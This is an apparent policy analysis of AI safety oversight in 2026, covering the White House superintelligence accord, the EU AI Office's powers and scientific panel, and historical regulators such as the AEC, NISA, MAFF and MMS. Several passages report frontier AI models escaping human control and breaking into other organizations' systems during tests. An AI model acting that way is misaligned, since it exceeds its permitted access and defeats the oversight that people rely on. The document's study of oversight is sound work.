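On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement, with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,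 summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

- They monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
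- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The external check is the closest to what a government unit does, but the auditor examines whether a company's controls work as the company intended. AISI or the center would examine what the model can do and how easily an attacker could misuse it. A company could therefore pass the audit with controls that work as designed but are too weak for the danger. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has even more reason than the center to keep the company happy, because it could lose income as well as access.

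None of the four layers includes a task for a government tester. The center can keep testing under its existing agreements, and a company could conceivably ask it to act as the external evaluator. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards for their systems, work that overlaps with what the Commerce Department assigned the center in 2025. If those meetings produce the standards everyone uses, the center may end up measuring models against rules written by the companies it tests.

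The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that it allows for its measures to become law later. A law based on the accord could leave most of the checking to private auditors, while one based on OpenAI's proposal would require the center to test the most capable models before release. OpenAI endorsed both the accord and the proposal within four months. A law could combine the two approaches, with private auditors checking a company's procedures and the center testing its models, but only the testing needs a government unit with early access.

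## The EU AI Office, which has legal powers

The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, a developer that withholds documents or refuses access to a model has risked a fine. A company that dislikes AISI or the US center can stop sending them its models, but it cannot do the same with the Office if it wants to sell in the European Union. But the Office also belongs to an executive that wants European AI to grow, so it is a test of whether legal powers make such a unit more independent.

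### Part of the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in January 2024 inside its digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. The Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, according to the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*. In law, then, the Office has no independence that commissioners would have to respect.

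The Commission appoints the Office's director, as it does its other senior officials. The first director, Lucilla Sioli, had run the same department's work on AI and digital industry. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for "tech sovereignty", security and democracy, oversees the department. Fortune (2026) describes tech sovereignty as a strategy that combines digital regulation with economic ambition, and counts the Office's expansion as part of it.

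The Office also promotes AI. In August it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. His brief covers "innovation and adoption, as well as model testing and evaluation", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has also invited European AI providers to present their products to a network of hubs that help businesses go digital, according to a Commission news item.

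### The powers and who uses them

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), by Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, sets out how the powers escalate. The table follows his account, and the last column gives the position in early December 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demanding technical documents, model reports and summaries of training data | Requests in August and November |
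| Evaluation | Testing a model, with access that can include its source code | None announced |
| Measures | Ordering a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

A 3% fine would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Office's staff can prepare such a fine, but the Commission imposes it, and major decisions of this kind normally go to all 27 commissioners, including those responsible for trade and industry. A commissioner could therefore vote on a finding about an American model while negotiating tariffs with the United States, and the Act doesn't require commissioners in that position to recuse themselves.

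The Commission can also settle a case without a fine. If a developer offers to deal with a risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that no further action is needed. This may fix a problem faster than a lawsuit would, but it also gives the Commission an easy way to avoid a confrontation.

A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Court review is a good safeguard against inflated findings, since the Commission would have to defend its evidence. It does much less to prevent softened findings, because a developer whom the Office leaves alone has no reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to sue the Commission for not imposing a fine.

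Outsiders also have few ways to prompt the Office to act. Its public complaints tool does not cover model developers' duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain about it through a separate channel, and people who work with a developer can report it anonymously. The anonymous channel may be the most useful, because insiders know about failures that no outside test would find.

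### The scientific panel

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. The European Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They may not work for a developer or take instructions from anyone, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio is a member, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

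The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the Office about a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the steps. Suppose Calder, the invented British developer, sells its model in the EU, and the panel learns that the model's safeguards failed in 18 of 20 attempts. To issue an alert, the experts need reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", and more than half of them, at least 31 of 60, must vote for the alert. They don't need the Office's permission. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at Calder.

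The Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. An alert doesn't count as complete while the Office is waiting for information it has requested. If the Office wants to act, it first informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. If not, it closes the alert. The European Commission's *Article 90*, the official text, says only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

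The regulation doesn't require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert or to tell the Board that it has done so, though the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents. The experts must keep confidential information to themselves, and the Commission can dismiss those who don't. So the Office could close a well-founded alert about Calder without anyone outside the Office and the panel hearing of it. The best protection is probably that 60 well-known scientists would know, and some of them might resign publicly.

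The panel's secretariat, which the Office runs together with the Commission's research center, must publish the panel's opinions unless this would disclose trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation doesn't define these interests, so if the Commission regarded a leading European company as one, it could withhold an opinion about that company on this ground.

The Commission also decides whether to renew an expert's term, which could make some members cautious, though most are academics with other jobs. Abate, who advises the Office, was still on the panel's list of members in November, so he has a vote on whether to send it a warning. One vote in 60 will rarely matter, but a panel meant to check the Office independently should not include anyone from inside it.

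The panel doesn't appear to have issued an alert, though it may have issued one without publishing it. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped human control, and a regular one on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the experts had contributed questions for the Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't mention an alert. Alerts matter most when the Office is reluctant to investigate, and the experts had little need for one here because the Office was already asking about the incidents.

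### What legislators postponed

The EU's main statement of its competitiveness goals is the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. The Commission wants to make Europe a leader in AI, and its plan calls for up to five very large computing centers, called gigafactories, and for at least tripling data center capacity within five to seven years. That July, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French model developer Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The pause would have covered both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications.

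Virkkunen still opposed a delay in September, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025). Two months later the Commission proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

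Competitiveness clearly influenced the Omnibus, but the companies got only half of what they had asked for. The law kept the duties of model developers and the Office's powers over them. It also expanded the Office's role by giving it sole supervision of systems that a developer builds on its own model. The proposal and the record of who voted for the delay are public.

Legislators had also built some leniency into the original Act. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Office is therefore following the law, rather than being timid, when it leaves such a model alone in 2026.

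The Commission's own choices are harder to judge. It planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts during the year before its powers began, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. Experts could apply until 14 September 2025, but the Commission appointed none until the following June, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months. Checking conflicts of interest and balancing nationalities among 60 experts takes time, and no evidence suggests that anyone delayed the panel to protect an industry. But no legislator voted for this gap, and it left the Commission without its main safeguard for most of the year.

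### The dispute over the code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but gives little detail on how. That detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Following the code is an accepted way for developers to show that they obey the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Christoph notes that the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other developers to expect more requests for information. Anyone who influenced the code therefore influenced what the Office later checks.

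Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in spring 2025 that large technology companies had enjoyed better access to the drafting. The developers had attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the work, while civil society groups had mostly taken part in large online meetings where participants voted for the questions they wanted answered. The drafts had also changed. A version from March 2025 listed some risks to society and fundamental rights, including large-scale discrimination, as optional for developers to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act protested to Virkkunen.

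When the Commission published the final code, it stressed that 13 independent experts had written it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including civil society groups. It also had a fair reason to hold separate workshops for developers, who know which tests are feasible. But participants who spend an hour with a drafter have more influence than those who vote in an online meeting.

Unequal access gave the companies an opportunity to influence the code. The March draft is better evidence that they did, although the independent experts could have narrowed the list of risks on their own because nobody knows how to measure discrimination by a general-purpose model well. The outcome was less favorable to the industry than the critics had feared. The code asks developers of the riskiest models to use outside testers, and the Commission's August notice still lists threats to fundamental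 rights among the risks that developers must address. To show capture, critics would need to match the companies' written comments to changes in the text and show that those changes harmed the public.

### The first four months

The Office was in informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic two days before its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies had just disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations during tests. Rules for evaluating models and conducting cases that can lead to fines came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

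The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, calls the Office's earlier supervision "very cooperative". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One sought information on security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks about compliance.

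In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and said several Chinese firms were too. She told the news agency dpa that competition might lead companies to release products they had not tested enough, and that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it should not put it on the market (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

The two American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Without the Office's legal powers, AISI or the US center could only have accepted the documents or asked for more.

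On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions about how many times their models had escaped, which models were involved and whether anything had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which limits what a duty to report can reveal.

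The Office also has less testing experience than its British and American counterparts. It was still building its own secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of a report by the German site Heise. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos. AISI had the model by April without any legal power to demand it, so until the Office's new powers took effect, good relations with a company were more useful for getting access than a law. The Office is also limited by staffing. Christoph cites an estimate by the think tank Pour Demain that it needs at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

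It's also unclear whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. Some lawyers argue that its exemption for research leaves the Office without authority over the summer's incidents, because the models escaped during testing, before any sale. The Commission could answer that the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to address dangers from their "development" as well as their use. If the lawyers are right, the Office has the least power over models not yet on sale, which are the focus of most of AISI's and the US center's work.

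Four months without a fine is not enough alone to suggest that the AI Office is protecting the industry. The closest comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The AI Office also began by questioning more than 30 companies, which an official who wanted to protect the industry would be unlikely to do.

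### Washington's interest

Most of the companies that the Office supervises are American, so its decisions also affect relations with the United States. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under another digital law, the Digital Markets Act, and Stan reports that Donald Trump threatened tariffs in response. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the administration might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as "an attack on US commercial interests". The US center has a mandate to oppose foreign regulation of the kind that the Office enforces.

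This pressure could make the Office's findings about American models more lenient, while Europe's wish for leading AI companies of its own could make them harsher, since restricting OpenAI's best model would help Mistral AI find customers. The Google fine suggests that the Commission will accept some risk of American retaliation, but other officials handled that case under a different law. The AI Office has not yet taken a step that costs an American company a comparable amount.

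Virkkunen has named two American companies and mentioned Chinese ones, but the Commission hasn't published the full list of recipients. If Mistral AI received the same questions about security and outside testing as its American rivals, that would be good evidence that the Office treats European developers the same as American ones. The questions about escaped models are different, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such incidents, which gave the Office an obvious reason to start with them.

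### Protected duties, unprotected timing

Andy Burnham abolished AISI's parent department in a day, and Howard Lutnick rewrote the US center's mandate in a press release. The Commission could reorganize the AI Office or replace its director just as easily, but it would still have to enforce the duties in the Act. To remove those duties, it would have to persuade the European Parliament and the member states. Even the partial delay in the Omnibus took eight months and left a public record.

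The law gives much less protection to decisions about when to act, because the Act mostly permits the Commission to use its powers and seldom specifies when it must. Suppose the panel's alert about Calder arrives a week before trade talks with Britain. An official who wants to avoid friction before the talks can ask the panel for more information, which keeps the two-week period from starting. He can then send Calder a second list of questions and, after that, invite it to offer commitments. Each step is lawful and could be good investigative practice. Under the counterfactual test, these steps would count against the Office only if it would have moved faster without the trade talks, and a court is unlikely to examine that question.

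The questions of 6 November may be the careful start of a case against OpenAI and Anthropic or a way to put off a harder decision. The Commission can show which by opening proceedings or explaining why it won't, but the Act sets no deadline for either.

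## Earlier cases where one body promoted an industry and policed its safety

Governments have previously given single bodies the job of both promoting an industry and keeping it safe. Governments broke up four of these bodies after an accident, an epidemic or a public quarrel. Investigators and historians could read their internal papers and question their officials, so these cases provide more evidence of how a promotional goal affects safety decisions than anything yet published about AISI, the US center or the EU AI Office.

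### The US Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already built the country's nuclear weapons, to encourage that industry and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) traces the urgency mainly to a fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, rather than to a shortage of electricity. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win. The AEC's competitiveness goal was therefore much like the one in Trump's AI Action Plan.

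The goal affected a licensing decision within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, then a new and complex design, within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that it had too little information to be sure the plant would not endanger the public. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. On 2 August the commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, one commissioner in the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily have granted it, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the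 governor of Michigan.

In a second case, in 1970 and 1971, the AEC tried to keep worrying test results quiet and withheld them even from the congressional committee that oversaw its work. Experimenters in Idaho had simulated a reactor that had lost its cooling water and found that about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The results were inconclusive because the model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licenses, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder program. The AEC had already diverted money to that program from safety research on existing reactors.

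The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held public hearings on emergency cooling without a disaster forcing it to do so. The hearings lasted 135 days and revealed disagreements among its own experts. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) reproduces testimony from Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critical campaign group, who was surprised by how many people at the government's laboratories shared his doubts.

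The AEC's regulators often imposed requirements that the industry opposed, despite the agency's duty to promote nuclear power. In 1971, the AEC proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases by a factor of about 100. The average wait for a construction permit also rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a study by a group that favors nuclear power.

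Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because critics objected that it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. President Nixon had also asked for a separate licensing agency after the Arab oil embargo because he wanted plants approved faster. President Ford signed the act on 11 October, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). A competitiveness goal therefore helped bring about the separation that safety campaigners wanted.

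Four years later, half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not made overall safety its main concern. The commission's chapter *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* adds that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced its practices. The NRC had inherited much of its work and outlook from the AEC's regulatory staff, whose habits changed more slowly than their duties under the new law.

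The NRC became much stricter after the accident and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. By the 1990s it faced pressure to be less strict, and in 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it based its rules more on measured risk. A former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists also praised the new inspection system that resulted, so the change was not simply a victory for the industry.

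The current pressure is more openly promotional. Congress ordered a new mission statement in 2024, and the January 2025 version includes "enabling" the use of nuclear technology. In May 2025 Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" and ordered it to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first sitting commissioner to be dismissed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. By statute, a president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but warn that the changes could damage public confidence in nuclear safety.

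### Japan's nuclear safety agency

From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry, so a strict inspector could later work for colleagues whose plans he had delayed.

The agency's lenience consisted mostly of failures to act. NISA and the operator, TEPCO, knew from 2006 that a tsunami higher than the ground at the Fukushima Daiichi plant could cut off all its electricity, but NISA did not make the company prepare for this. It also failed to pass on precautions that American regulators had ordered after the September 2001 attacks and that might have prevented the accident.

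On 11 March 2011 such a tsunami struck, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a ten-member commission that included scientists, lawyers and doctors. It held 900 hours of hearings and described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

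This doesn't prove that the agency's place in the economy ministry caused the failure. Much of the report describes a company that knew more than its regulators and used that advantage to put off expensive work, which could happen to a regulator in any ministry. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was outside the economy ministry, yet its 1990 guidelines said designers need not consider a long loss of all power. The Diet's investigators also found that the regulators lacked expertise, and they warned that replacing people and renaming institutions would not solve the problem.

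The Diet created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and it comes under the environment ministry. Many of its first staff came from NISA. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath the reactor, its first such refusal under the new safety standards. The refusal is good evidence of independence, since the government wanted more reactors running. Only 14 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted by the end of that year, though court cases and local opposition caused some of the delay.

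The Authority also came under pressure in 2023, when the government wanted to let reactors run for more than 60 years and to move control of their operating lifetimes to the economy ministry. The commissioners approved the accompanying safety rules four to one, but some who voted in favour complained that they had been rushed to meet a timetable set outside the Authority.

The private Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), which reviewed ten years of reforms, described a different weakness. Under what one interviewee called "homework style" regulation, the authority sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone then treats the plant as safe. A regulator can work this way even if it has no duty to promote the industry. The commission contrasted this style with setting an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and letting the operator choose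 the method.

### The British agriculture ministry and BSE

The British Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) supported farmers and the food industry, and shared responsibility for food safety with the health department. In November 1986 its veterinary laboratory identified a new fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). Within weeks, a pathologist there warned colleagues that it could severely affect exports, and possibly people. For the first half of 1987 the laboratory restricted what its staff could tell outsiders, which probably slowed the reporting of cases.

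In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised ministers that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for years but largely forgot the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beef burger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. More than 170 people in Britain have died of the human form of the disease.

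An inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. Its findings support critics of combined duties less than its reputation suggests. It concluded that the government had not lied and that MAFF had no policy of favoring producers at consumers' expense. It found that officials believed the risk was remote, feared an alarmist overreaction and ran a campaign of reassurance that proved a mistake. They were slow to turn decisions into rules, and did not tell the people enforcing precautions in slaughterhouses that human lives might depend on those precautions.

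Phillips judged what officials intended, whereas the counterfactual test is whether they would have acted differently without an industry to protect. An honest official with no beef exports to worry about would have had less reason to fear an overreaction, so MAFF could fail the test even if Phillips was right about its policy. But the health department, which was not responsible for farming, also accepted the reassurance.

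Tony Blair commissioned the plan for the Food Standards Agency while still in opposition. Parliament passed the Food Standards Act in 1999, and the agency opened in April 2000, six months before the Phillips inquiry reported, so the inquiry can't have prompted the separation. The agency works outside any minister's department, and the act lets it publish its advice.

In 2010 a later government took nutrition policy in England and much of food labeling away from the agency. When horsemeat turned up in beef products in 2013, the National Audit Office found that the division of responsibilities had caused confusion about who was in charge. Separation had clarified the agency's purpose in 2000, but the 2010 changes made it harder for officials to work together.

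### The US Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) opened in 1982 inside the Department of the Interior. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated the safety of drilling. The presidential commission on the Gulf oil spill wrote that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*).

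The Minerals Management Service's rules left many critical decisions to the companies. They did not require a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well is leaking, and included no detailed requirements for testing cement. On 20 April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig misread such a pressure test at BP's Macondo well. The blowout killed 11 people and led to by far the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

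The commission did not put most of the blame on the combined duty. A passage reproduced in *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) says responsibility is "best not assigned to MMS alone". It also blames the industry, members of Congress and several administrations, who had resisted or failed to support stronger rules and more money for inspectors. The commission's chairmen also said the regulators lacked expertise and were "consistently outmatched" by the industry, according to KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011).

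The political scientist Christopher Carrigan went further. As The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports, he argued that the notorious misconduct at MMS, such as accepting gifts from oil companies, had mostly occurred in the revenue unit, which was far from the safety offices in both location and function. Congress had also paid little attention to the agency's safety work, focusing mainly on how well it collected money. *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that MMS did what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it issued permits quickly. If so, a separate safety agency would have faced the same political expectations.

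The Interior secretary ordered the breakup in May 2010. A new office took over revenue collection, and by late 2011 separate bureaus handled leasing and safety. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, called the first steps "a move to the good" but not enough, because he wanted the safety body to be more independent.

Leasing and safety were separate for less than 15 years. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that put both back into a single bureau, according to Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026). The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* says the merger will strengthen safety, reduce duplication and advance the administration's "energy dominance". It keeps the existing safety rules and leaves revenue collection separate.

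The order justifies the merger partly on the grounds that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the organization of MMS. Carrigan's work gives this some support. But the order omits the commission's finding that government oversight had also failed. Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's auditors to examine the merger and a proposed 20% cut in staff, according to the Office of Rep. Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. A smaller staff might harm inspections more than a shared director would.

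### How researchers measure independence

Because case histories can't show how often formal protection works, researchers score the laws of many agencies and compare the scores with what happens in practice. The best-known index, from the Swiss political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi's *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002), covers 33 European regulators and divides formal independence into five parts.

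| Part of the index | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Head of the agency | A long fixed term and protection from dismissal |
| Management board | The same protections for its members |
| Government and parliament | Few duties to report, and no minister who can overturn decisions |
| Money and organization | Income from outside the government's budget, and control over staff |
| Powers | Sole authority to regulate the sector |

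Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. For example, a director's term of more than eight years scores 1, and no fixed term scores 0. Gilardi averaged the scores within each part and then averaged the five parts. The equal weights are a weakness, because a minister who can dismiss a director at will may not need any other form of control.

AISI and the US center would score close to zero on this index because they have almost none of these protections. The NRC would score high on the questions about its leaders, who have five-year terms and legal protection from dismissal, but Trump still dismissed one of them, Hanson.

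Martino Maggetti examined this difference between law and practice in *De Facto Independence After Delegation* (2007). He studied 16 agencies in Western Europe and surveyed their staff about contacts with politicians and regulated companies. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its links to similar bodies abroad also mattered. With only 16 agencies, a few unusual ones can change the pattern, and staff may overrate their own independence.

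Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop were more optimistic about the law. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), they compared a larger group of agencies, using the turnover of agency heads as a sign of political influence, and found that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice. The two studies are compatible, since a law can make independence more likely without guaranteeing it. They also measured different things. A head who always agrees with the minister may keep his job for years, and a measure based on turnover would count him as independent.

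By that measure the US center would do badly, but AISI would do well despite its lack of formal protection, because it has had the same chair since 2023.

In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2015), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 agencies in 16 West European countries. He found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get a post when the agency had more formal independence. Ministers who can't give a regulator orders have more reason to choose someone who already shares their aims.

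### Whether independence improves results

Researchers know most about the effects of independence at central banks, because inflation is easy to measure. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). Rich countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but inflation tended to be higher where the central bank's governor changed often. Legal independence therefore seems to matter mainly where governments usually obey their own laws.

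Evidence about safety is much weaker. Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested the common claim that competing missions made regulators fail before the financial crisis, the Gulf spill and Fukushima. His statistical analysis found that agencies combining regulation with other duties scored worse on White House performance ratings of federal programs than agencies with one kind of duty. But he argued that splitting them could lose useful coordination, so the lower scores did not show that separation would help. The ratings also measured how well officials thought a program was managed, not how many accidents it prevented.

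Comparisons like these also have a selection problem, because governments tend to grant independence where they already want what an independent body would do. Suppose 20 countries regulate the same dangerous industry. Ten have governments that care about safety and average one serious accident per decade, and the other ten average three. Eight of the careful governments create an independent regulator, but only two of the careless ones do. Now assume that independence itself has no effect at all:

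- Countries with an independent regulator: (8 × 1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 10 = 1.4 accidents per decade
- Countries without one: (2 × 1 + 8 × 3) ÷ 10 = 2.6 accidents per decade

A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that independence cuts accidents almost by half, when the whole difference comes from how much the governments cared. Gilardi's results suggest that this problem is real. He found that governments gave regulators more independence where they needed investors to trust their promises, as in telecommunications and electricity, and tended to give safety regulators less.

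The four cases have the opposite bias, because they are famous for having gone wrong, and combined bodies that work don't prompt inquiries. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate its safety from 1958 until 1996, when Congress removed most of the promotional duty after a crash in Florida. Flying became far safer in those 38 years. But airlines lose passengers after a crash, so promotion and safety conflicted less in aviation than at MMS.

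Rare disasters are also poor evidence of whether a reform worked. MMS existed for 28 years and had one disaster on the scale of Macondo. If the risk stayed at one in 28 years, there would still be about a 59% chance of going 15 years without another. The apparent absence of a comparable blowout while leasing and safety were separate is therefore hardly any evidence that separating them reduced the risk.

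### How far the comparison reaches AI

Writers on AI policy compare AI with these industries, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared it with nuclear power. *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine auditing systems in industries such as nuclear power. It concludes that public bodies should carry out the most sensitive tests of AI models themselves and might need hundreds of employees in a large jurisdiction. The comparison supports giving testers more staff and access, but it doesn't show that separating them from industry promotion would make their findings more accurate. Members of the House Science Committee who worried about keeping the US center in the Commerce Department raised a concern closer to the one that led to the AEC being split up.

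The main difference between these agencies and today's AI safety units is legal power. The AEC and NISA could keep a reactor from operating, and MMS could refuse a drilling permit, so the industry had a strong reason to influence them. AISI and the US center can't stop a release. Among today's units, only the EU AI Office has comparable powers, and it sits inside the Commission much as NISA sat inside the economy ministry.

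AISI and the US center have more in common with the advisers inside the older bodies. The 1956 reactor committee could not block the Detroit plant, much as the US center could not block Fable 5. The AEC's leaders overruled the committee and kept its report from the public. Congress responded the following year by making the committee permanent in law and its licensing reports public, 17 years before it divided the AEC. Southwood's working party on BSE had no legal power either. Ministers published its report, but publication alone didn't keep its warning in what they told the public.

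The older regulators also dealt with technology that changed more slowly. An inspector could learn a reactor design over years, although some of the technology, such as the breeder reactor and the large plants of the late 1960s, was not yet well understood. Frontier models change within months, so a testing unit that loses half a year to a reorganization could miss an entire generation of models.

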